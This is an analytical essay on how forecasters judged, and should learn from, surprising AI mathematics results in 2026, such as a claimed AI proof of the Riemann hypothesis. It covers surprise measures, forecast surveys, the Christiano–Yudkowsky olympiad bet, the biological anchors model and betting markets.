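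Alpöge gave Claude more guidance than Anthropic reports for the 3-SAT algorithm. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* says he worked with Claude for about six weeks. His letter says that he had Claude combine two ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was already new, and guided it to the right counterpart for the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that he announced a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. An expert therefore helped choose the approach, and Claude carried it further than he could follow at the time. But AI may have contributed before their collaboration, since his timeline starts with an OpenAI result of 6 October on the determinants used in Stepanov's method.

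Nobody has yet found a second complete proof. But a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years without AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo and his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had planned another year of work. Conrad said the choice they faced was difficult because silence would have strengthened the belief that human creativity needs AI.

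About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported finding problems with the argument with the help of AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy was correct, and the problems were still unresolved in late November. On page 522, where the main theorems about the location of the zeros should be, Masullo had left a note to state and prove them.

If Masullo's approach works, one person was close to a proof by another route, and the problem had come within human reach. Forecasters should then lower their estimate of its difficulty, though Claude would still deserve credit for speed. If the approach fails, the estimate should hardly change, because people have produced flawed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis for generations. Conrad and Vakil's support makes this attempt more credible than most, but while its central theorems are missing, it provides little evidence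 of how hard the problem was.

### How a known solution distorts judgment

A solution usually looks easier to find after someone has found it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. He asked everyone to estimate how likely each outcome had been, and asked those who had been told the ending to answer as if they did not know it. People who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not.

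In his letter, for example, Alpöge reported that Claude had chosen a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians, and then added, "what else could it be?" The choice looked inevitable to him only after he had seen it. Similarly, the people who simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis already knew that the hypothesis was false and had a working algorithm, while the original models had neither advantage. In 3-SAT itself, likewise, checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the conditions, but finding one that satisfies them all may take an enormous search.

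Judgments that experts recorded before the solution appeared are a partial remedy, which is why Tao's remark in March is useful. For less famous problems, a researcher could ask specialists who have not seen the solutions to rank a mixed list of solved and unsolved problems by difficulty. OpenAI could do this with the roughly 4,000 problems it gave its model. If the specialists ranked the solved problems as no easier than the rest, the solutions were not obvious beforehand, even if they look simple now.

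## Comparing the result with forecasts made beforehand

After a milestone, people easily misremember how likely they had thought it was. If they wrote down a probability beforehand, we can measure how surprising the result was without relying on memory. With enough of these forecasts, we can also check whether people misjudged AI progress in general or only some tasks.

### Measuring a surprise

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest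 existential risk forecasting tournament?*

The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. On the olympiad question the superforecasters score

$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong scores 1. People usually average the score over many questions.

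The other common measure is *bits of surprise*. If a forecaster gave an event the probability $p$ and it happened, the surprise is $\log_2(1/p)$, which for the superforecasters comes to

$$\log_2(1/0.023) \approx 5.4 \text{ bits}$$

The gold medal gave the superforecasters 5.4 bits of surprise and the experts 3.5. A fair coin landing heads gives 1 bit, so the superforecasters were about as surprised as they would be by five or six heads in a row. Bits distinguish small probabilities better than Brier scores do. If the superforecasters had said 0.01%, their Brier score would have risen only from 0.95 to 1.00, but their surprise would have risen from 5.4 bits to 13.3.

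One large surprise does not prove that a forecaster was careless. Someone who assigns a 2.3% probability to each of a hundred events should expect two or three of them to happen. We also can't tell from either number whether people were wrong about AI or about the task. To find out, we need forecasts for many different tasks.

### Rescaling the experts' dates

AI Impacts surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016. It asked how many years it would take until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a simple program. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition gave laboratories a year to do the task, he used the experts' forecasts for 5.5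 years after the survey. They had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that AI had publicly done ten. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.21.

Levermore then tested whether the experts had misjudged the general pace of AI progress. He lengthened or shortened all their predicted times by the same factor and scored the altered forecasts the same way. If AI had been moving 1.5 times as fast as the experts thought, dividing all the predicted times by 1.5 should have improved the score.

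| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| All dates 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

Every change made the score worse. Two tasks show why. The experts gave AI an even chance of answering simple factual questions better than an expert within five years, and it did so in time. Multiplying that forecast by 1.5 moves the date past the cut-off and raises the penalty from 0.25 to 0.81. Their forecast for writing a high-school essay that would get high marks was seven years, and Levermore judged that AI had not yet done this. Dividing that forecast by 1.5 moves the date inside the cut-off and raises the penalty from 0.01 to 0.25.

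Since no common factor helped, the experts' remaining errors were mostly about particular tasks. Under Levermore's scoring rule, over 70% of their total penalty came from six tasks that AI had done but that counted as only 10% likely. These were writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no agreed answer, explaining its moves in a game, transcribing speech, and making a video of a scene from a new angle. AI had not managed four tasks that the experts had given at least a 50% chance: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and laundry. Levermore likewise found that AI had progressed faster than expected in language and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

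If a common factor had improved the score, the improvement would still have had two possible explanations. Suppose ability starts at zero and grows by $g$ a year, so AI can do a task of difficulty $D$ after $D/g$ years. Doubling $g$ halves the time until AI can do each task, but so does halving every $D$. The test can therefore detect a misjudged pace, but it can't distinguish fast-growing ability from a shared error about difficulty.

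The result is also fragile. Only seven tasks had a probability between 50% and 89%, and only one had a higher probability. Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest one the experts had been asked about, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after six counted as 10% likely between those dates. If we apply this rule to the medians he lists, we again get 0.21 for the original forecasts, but only 0.23 to 0.25 for the four rescaled versions. The original forecasts still do best, but by a smaller margin. He also had to judge which tasks AI had done, and his 90% confidence interval for the number done ran from 7 to 15. The shuffled score comes from a single random shuffle.

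The survey's wording also affected the forecasts. The researchers said ten years when asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, but they gave only a 27.5% chance when asked how likely it was within ten years. A hit within ten years would therefore have been a surprise of 1 bit or 1.9 bits, depending on the question.

Perhaps the most serious limit is that the forecasts were scored in 2023. For 19 of the 32 tasks, the experts had thought AI would take at least ten years to reach a 50% chance of success, so they scored well only because little had happened yet. They expected AI to need 35 years to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and 50 years to produce theorems worthy of a top journal. Both forecasts scored almost perfectly, but after the mathematical results of 2026, the second looks about forty years too late.

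### Surprise at language models

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new respondents. Scott Alexander compares the two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* and finds the 2016 forecasts remarkably accurate. AI was ahead of the median forecast date on six tasks and behind it on six, counting overdue tasks it still couldn't do. The 2022 forecasts did badly. By his count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the new median dates and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% intervals.

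Some of those errors were about things AI had already done. A program beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027. The other errors are more informative. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, achieved five of the tasks, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years by their median forecasts.

Alexander suggests that many respondents answer with a length of time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If someone always says "about six years" for a moderately hard task, and AI achieves the task in 2022, their forecast from 2016 will be right and the same forecast made in 2022 will be wrong. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to the same wait. The good score for 2016 may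 therefore be partly luck. When people with this habit are surprised, much of the surprise comes from how they answer surveys rather than from misjudging AI or the task.

Forecasts of test scores avoid some of this vagueness. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best AI scores a year ahead. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* reports that the forecasters expected 57% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and the best model got 68%. On MATH, a test of competition math problems, the best model got 50%. The forecasters had expected the top score to rise from 7% to 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

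The MATH result came from a single paper, which Google published one day before the deadline. If the paper had appeared two days later, the best published score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. The gap between a forecast and the result at a single deadline can depend heavily on when a laboratory publishes.

Steinhardt made new predictions in 2022 for the following year and did much better. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU score at the 66th. But superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were too cautious again. Across four AI questions (MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and the olympiad), they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. The four results rest on overlapping skills, so one mistake about language models could explain all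 four low forecasts. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the superforecasters' probabilities and treat the combined result as a 1 in 32,000 event.

The tournament's forecasters were not cautious about technology in general. They were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The error in the AI forecasts was specific to AI, and the 2016 survey suggests that much of it was specific to language and code.

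### A bet with its conclusions written in advance

A *declared update* is a statement, made before an event, of how much one's beliefs will change if it happens. It prevents people from interpreting the event afterward in whatever way suits them. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made an unusually detailed one. They disagreed about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, and after a long search for a question on which their predictions differed, they settled on whether an AI would win gold at the olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

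Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set the stakes in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

$$\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

of credit, because he had thought it twice as likely. If no AI did, Christiano would gain $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about an eighth of a bit. The stakes are lopsided because both men expected failure, so failure would hardly have shown who understood AI better. An observer who trusted them equally could, in principle, trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. Christiano added that a smaller change would be reasonable, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

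He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his beliefs about AI. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump to far more powerful AI, from 30% to about 50%. It would also suggest that he was too confident in his forecasts generally.

Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, which is 1 bit of evidence, while the medal itself would be a surprise of 3.6 bits to someone who gave it 8%. Christiano therefore expected much of the surprise to be about olympiad mathematics. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and listed several questions on which it would give him little evidence. One was whether trends are a good guide to AI progress, since theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. Another was whether progress is smooth in fields that attract heavy investment,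 since theorem proving had attracted little. For his numbers to be consistent, four years without a gold medal should have lowered the 25% to about 23.7%.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those olympiads. He said that if an AI won gold without solving it, he would change his mind in the same direction but by less. The AIs that won gold in 2025 solved five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest. (AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but it took days, and under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve.) Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, so Yudkowsky gained his bit. By the terms Christiano had declared, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have risen, but to less than 40%.

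Christiano had anticipated that a medal could be misleading if the exam happened to be easy for machines. He wrote that one of the four olympiads would quite likely be easy in this way, and this possibility accounted for most of his 8% estimate. The 2025 exam fits that description fairly well, since Epoch AI considers the five solved problems easy to medium.

The case for a hard takeoff is less clear. Christiano reasoned that a medal would show that progress depends more on engineering effort than on the slow, smooth improvement of ever larger models. A medal for a special-purpose theorem prover would have been good evidence for this. But OpenAI and Google won with language models, and general improvements in those models may explain much of their success. Christiano did not distinguish between these routes in his declaration. After the bet was settled, one commenter admitted to having lost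 track of the views behind the original disagreement.

The tournament's experts gave a probability of 8.6%, close to Christiano's. Another commenter on the bet had believed that most people in deep learning would give a probability above Yudkowsky's 16%. Yudkowsky also thought the medal was unlikely, though less unlikely than Christiano and the experts did, and his 16% corresponds to 2.6 bits of surprise.

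A confident forecaster should say what they would conclude if their forecast failed. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, for example, the bettor said that if AI did not come close, he would conclude that search works much less well in mathematics than in games like Go, and that superintelligence was further away.

Declared updates are a kind of conditional forecast, such as the chance of transformative AI by 2040 if an AI wins a gold medal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that specialised AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. It also warns that people can mistake correlation for causation in conditional forecasts. That matters when choosing a policy, but not here, because the forecaster is treating the medal as evidence about transformative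 AI rather than as a cause of it.

### Forecasts in several fields

In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) forecast an easier and a harder milestone in each of five fields. The author thought AI had about an 80% chance of reaching the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of reaching the harder one. The table shows how she scored them on 13 August.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
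|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2*, like a top player after 50 hours: not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story: close | A ten-minute film of festival standard: not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | A first-rate text adventure or visual novel: not done |
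| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad: done | A paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

She gave five tasks an 80% chance of success by the end of the year and five a 20% chance, so she expected five successes. If successes came evenly through the year, about three would have come by mid-August. She counted roughly four, which fits her impression that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

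The differences between fields are more useful than the total. She judged that logistics and video were roughly on track, games and game design were a bit ahead, and mathematics was well ahead. If AI were ahead of schedule by the same amount at everything, logistics and video would have been early too. Some of the surprise in mathematics therefore reflects faster progress in AI generally, because other fields were also slightly early. The rest is specific to mathematics, or to the wider class of tasks whose results are easy to check. Her forecast for software, which is also in that class, had already looked too low by early March, as Planned Obsolescence reported at the time.

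Each field had only two tasks, and the thresholds may not have been equally demanding. She later decided that she had set the two video tasks too close together. The paper milestone is also ambiguous. AI had proved more than a dozen open results that summer, but several people told her it could not yet explain its work well enough to write the paper alone.

The fact that AI hasn't done a task also doesn't always show that it can't. She thought AI agents might already be able to organise a birthday party, but only with more preparation and money than anyone wants to put into one. Developers had much stronger reasons to attempt famous mathematical problems.

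She did not automatically move up her forecasts for more extreme milestones, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. This choice would bias the results in all five fields, so comparing the fields with one another cannot reveal the error, but comparing them with work that is harder to specify might.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, made an earlier comparison of this kind in *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* It found that progress in StarCraft and programming had surprised its users, but progress in protein folding and poker had not. Shortly before a program beat a professional StarCraft player in January 2019, users had thought such a win was 18 months away. But AI mastered *Montezuma's Revenge*, a hard Atari game, two and a half years later than forecast. The essay points out that good forecasters should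 be too optimistic about as often as they are too pessimistic. Anyone who counts early milestones as evidence of fast progress therefore has to count the late ones too.

### Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. According to thezvi, the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and near 2035 a week before Anthropic's mathematician announced a proof. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize solution would follow AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem before the end of the year. When an event with a forecast probability of 10% happens, the surprise is 3.3 bits, which is less than the olympiad medal was for superforecasters who made their forecasts in 2022.

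The most striking forecast came from Terence Tao, who suggested in mid-October that a proof might come "maybe 2050". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* adds that he expected it to take people working with a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. We can't convert a tentative date into bits without knowing how uncertain he was. But the forecast was recent, made about ten days after OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes as a stepping stone to the full one. The full proof in November also surprised Jonathan Keating, despite that earlier result. He had not expected to see even the quasi-Riemann proof in his lifetime, and he told Hindustan Times that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking."

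Other informed people also expected a longer wait. In an RTVI column published after the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*, the Russian mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky guessed that most of the remaining prize problems would be solved within five to ten years. He said he would drink champagne to his mistake if they were all solved before New Year.

Metaculus forecasts are weaker evidence because many users seldom revise their predictions. In *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), users predict when an AI working independently will solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median was December 2033 in January 2025, with 14 forecasters, and December 2035 by June 2026, with 17. It moved two years later while AI won olympiad gold and disproved the unit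 distance conjecture.

A question with more forecasters also barely moved. Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* had a probability of 40% from 223 forecasters in December 2024 and 38% from 230 in November 2025. Few of them had probably come back to reconsider, though they may have thought that a year with an olympiad gold medal had brought no news.

Forecasts that haven't been updated make a crowd look more surprised than an attentive person would be. Suppose that five people each give an event a 2% chance in July, and that by November new results justify 20%. If only two of them return to the site to update, the median is still 2%, and the event counts as a surprise of 5.6 bits. If all five had updated, it would have been 2.3 bits. The extra 3.3 bits come from evidence that was available before the event. thezvi allows for this in the Riemann forecast and guesses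 that the crowd's real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026.

A question's rules can also exaggerate or hide a surprise. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The median for 2030 was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027. A solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication, so even the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 cannot count before late 2028. Mayland's 2% for 2027 may therefore prove right, although AI had solved two of the problems by the end of November 2026.

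Mayland also wrote down how he might be wrong. If AI succeeded sooner than he thought, he expected to find that he had both underestimated the pace of progress and overestimated how hard the problems were for AI, two errors that few forecasters have distinguished so plainly in advance. He mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines.

### News that someone already expected

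Someone who thought an event very likely should learn little when it happens. Probability theory puts a limit on how much. If a forecaster gave the event $E$ a probability of $P(E)$, the probability of any other claim $H$ can rise to at most

$$P(H \mid E) \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}$$

because $H$ and $E$ together can't be more probable than $H$ alone. Suppose two people each give a 25% chance that AI will automate most research by 2030. One was 90% sure that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so the proof can raise that 25% to 28% at most. The other gave the proof a 10% chance, and for that person the limit allows any increase at all.

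Yudkowsky made an informal version of this argument in December 2024, after an AI model had made a large leap on mathematics tests. He wrote about how people would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. Since they would predictably hear such news at some point, he argued, they could feel that way now "instead of acting surprised LATER." Someone who is nearly certain that an event will happen, and knows it will make them more worried about AI, has no reason to wait until then to become more worried.

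The argument works for whether something will happen, but not fully for when. A forecaster may be 95% sure that AI will eventually prove the hypothesis and still expect it around 2035. A proof in 2026 should then barely change their view of whether AI can do it, but should considerably change their view of the pace. thezvi replied to Yudkowsky along these lines in the same month. He advised people to feel the shock at once, let some of it fade each day that the expected date receded, and keep some for the day the news arrived. When the proof came, he was only slightly shocked, because the earlier mathematical results of 2026 had already changed his mind.

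People can easily claim afterwards that they weren't surprised, so such claims need a record made beforehand. Matt Schwartz has one, since he bet in December 2024 that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and won $200. A social media user called Myk named the exact day. In July 2026 he posted a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November, the day Lean experts confirmed the real proof. But in the same story, AI proves that P equals NP in January and overturns Gödel's theorem in February. Thousands of people were posting dates for AI milestones, so somebody was likely to name the right day, even without understanding AI any better than Tao did.

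## Revising forecasts for tasks not yet done

How a surprise should change forecasts for other tasks depends on how much of it the forecaster attributes to AI's ability and how much to the difficulty of the task. If AI is more capable than the forecaster thought, another task is closer to the extent that it requires the same abilities. If the forecaster misjudged the first task's difficulty, that correction should change the forecast for another task only if the forecaster misjudged both in the same way.

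Suppose a forecaster expected AI to prove a certain theorem in 2031, and AI proves it in 2026. If AI ability grows by 1 unit a year, the surprise is 5 units. Suppose the forecaster was also twice as unsure about the theorem's difficulty as about AI's ability. Then a fifth of the surprise goes to ability, which is $\Delta A = 1$ unit higher than expected, and the rest goes to difficulty, which is $\Delta D = 4$ units lower than expected.

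Let $\rho_A$ be the correlation between the forecaster's errors about AI's ability at the theorem and at some later task, and let $\rho_D$ be the correlation between the errors about the two difficulties. If the forecaster was equally unsure about both tasks and ability at the later task grows by $g$ units a year, that task should arrive sooner by

$$\frac{\rho_A\,\Delta A + \rho_D\,\Delta D}{g} \text{ years}$$

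The table applies this to three tasks that the forecaster had expected at the start of 2036. The correlations are invented.

| Later task | $\rho_A$ | $\rho_D$ | Years sooner | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving another famous theorem | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9 | Early 2033 |
| Inventing a better way to train AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | Late 2034 |
| Organising a wedding | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Late 2035 |

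The forecast for the other theorem should move 2.9 years earlier than 2036, even though the forecaster attributes most of the surprise to difficulty. Two of those 2.9 years come from shared error. None of the three dates should move a full five years just because AI was five years early once. The calculation treats the gain in ability as a one-off jump. If ability is growing faster, the gain will be larger by 2036 and all three dates should be earlier still.

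The correlations are hard to estimate. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on most tests rise together and almost any two tasks look closely related. A more informative check is whether models that beat the trend on one kind of task also beat it on the other.

AI can't do a task that needs several abilities until it has all of them. Suppose a job requires finding proofs and managing people, and a forecaster expected AI to do the first well enough by 2030 and the second by 2034. If AI learns to find the proofs in 2027, the forecast for the whole job is still 2034.

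### The biological anchors model

Some forecasting models treat difficulty and growth separately from the start. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) does this by measuring both in computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who also wrote the Planned Obsolescence forecasts for 2026, wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). She defined TAI as a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

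Her measure of difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she used the human brain as a guide and considered six ways of counting the computation that went into producing it. For three of them, she imagined a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain, and estimated

$$\text{training operations} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

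Here $F$ is the number of operations the network performs to process as much data as a person processes in one second, and $P$ is the number of adjustable values in the network. Her central estimates were about $10^{16}$ for $F$ and $3 \times 10^{14}$ for $P$. The term $K P^{\alpha}$ gives the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network.

The horizon length $H$ is how many seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. It may be about one word for writing grammatical English, but years for some skills that evolution shaped over generations. The training requirement is proportional to $H$, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. Her range ran from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

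Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the model gives the weight and the median requirement for each anchor.

| Anchor | Basis | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, $H$ up to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
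| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, $H$ from 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, $H$ from 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations.

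Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's economic output. Combining these trends with the computation requirements, she estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

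### What went wrong with the date

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, concludes that most of the model held up but that its forecast date was about twenty years too late. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. The computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, while the review puts the expected growth at 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap.

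The review describes the distance to transformative AI as about twelve factors of ten. Covering that distance takes about 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it is 10.7-fold. (Cotra's own date was later than either figure implies because she expected spending and prices to change more slowly in later decades.) A tenfold mistake about the requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years at the slower rate. Underestimating growth therefore moved the date as much as overestimating the requirement by a factor of about 300,000 would have. Critics had mostly attacked the anchors used to estimate the requirement, especially the one that assumes our average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode worm.

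Cotra had based her figure for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can directly improve performance on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task. Even if she had used the image-recognition rate unchanged, the 22 years would have fallen only to about 18. Most of the error came from using a rate from a task too different from building the most advanced AI.

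She had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Before the error was known, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He mainly criticized the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, and gave algorithmic progress as a secondary example.

When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. An advantage of this structure is that a forecaster can replace one number, whereas someone who had written down only "2050" would not have known what to correct. But this doesn't prove that 2030 is right. According to the review, the anchors may have produced a reasonable average by luck.

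### Which number a milestone should change

With the parts separate, a forecaster can ask which one a new result bears on.

| Result | Part of the model to revise |
|---|---|
| A new model matches an old one after a third of the training computation | Algorithms |
| The same chips cost half as much as expected | Hardware prices |
| A company pays for a training run ten times larger than expected | Spending |
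| A model does a job that seemed to need far more training computation | Requirement for that job and related ones |

Forecasters should also revise their beliefs when an expected result doesn't appear. If growth of 10.7-fold a year continued through 2026, the largest training runs have reached the equivalent of roughly $10^{29}$ operations with 2020 methods. That is above the median for the lifetime anchor, yet AI hasn't changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters should allow some time for the effects to spread, but also move some weight from the lifetime anchor to higher requirements. This changes the forecast date very little because the anchor had a weight of only 5%.

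It is harder to tell which part of the forecast the Riemann proof should change. The proof is no evidence about chip prices, and unless Anthropic publishes how much computation went into training Claude, outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from better algorithms and how much from a larger training run. They also can't tell how much the proof should lower the requirement for transformative AI, which includes abilities that mathematics may not need.

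Forecasters can attribute a surprise only to numbers that they treated as uncertain in the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. If the growth rates are fixed and AI arrives early, a forecaster using the model has to conclude that the requirement was low.

### P versus NP after the Riemann proof

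Within days of the Riemann proof, bettors had to judge how much it carried over to P versus NP, another of the Millennium problems. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check efficiently. Checking a completed Sudoku is easy, for example, while solving a very large one seems much harder. The question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and most computer scientists think not.

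In late November 2026 the writer Patrick McKenzie noted that a betting market on someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 had gone from 5% to over 50% in about a week. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, partly because he thought the price should already have been above 5%. He had no strong view on the new price for 2028, but thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low to be consistent with it. He also thought that a 16% chance of a verified solution within the next 37 days was too high, though not impossible. He wrote that anyone who had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 should not change their beliefs so much when one arrived.

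The limit on how far expected news can move a belief makes his last point precise. A rise from 5% to 50% is possible only for someone who gave the Riemann proof a probability of 10% or less. At exactly 10%, they must also have been certain that P versus NP would not be solved before 2028 unless the Riemann proof came first. Someone who gave the proof 1% could justify the same rise more easily, because they would only need to think the proof had a 10% chance in a world where P versus NP is solved before 2028. Many people had thought the proof that unlikely, so the size of the jump isn't irrational in itself.

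But the starting price is hard to defend. In October, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, a problem central to P versus NP. The market was still at 5% weeks later, then rose tenfold after a number theory result that is less closely related to P versus NP. Much of the rise was probably a late response to earlier news.

The prices are also hard to reconcile. If the chance of a solution stayed at 16% for every 37 days, the cumulative chance would reach about 85% by the end of 2027. A price near 50% for that date makes sense only if traders thought a solution was especially likely in the next few weeks, perhaps because of rumours that a laboratory already had one. Such a price reflects beliefs about what companies may be hiding as well as about AI's ability.

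The proof is weaker evidence of how difficult P versus NP is. It adapted an argument that had already worked in a simpler setting, which is no reason to think P versus NP has a similar starting point. Even a solution might not have practical applications. In The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), analysts at the research firm K33 cite the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who thinks that P may equal NP but that a proof might be of little use. Such a proof might not reveal the fast algorithm whose existence it establishes, and the algorithm might still take too long to run.

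Estimates of the Riemann hypothesis's own difficulty are also still changing. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof to 300,000, and to 76,000 by compressing the code as much as they could. Levent Alpöge had admitted that his code was full of garbage, so part of the reduction came from cleaning it up. Still, the shorter proof removes much of the reason to think the problem required an enormously long argument.

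### How far mathematical ability extends

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything testable. He compared the proof to a private company producing a huge quantity of uranium enriched to 15%. That is too weak for a bomb, but the same production line may be able to enrich uranium further.

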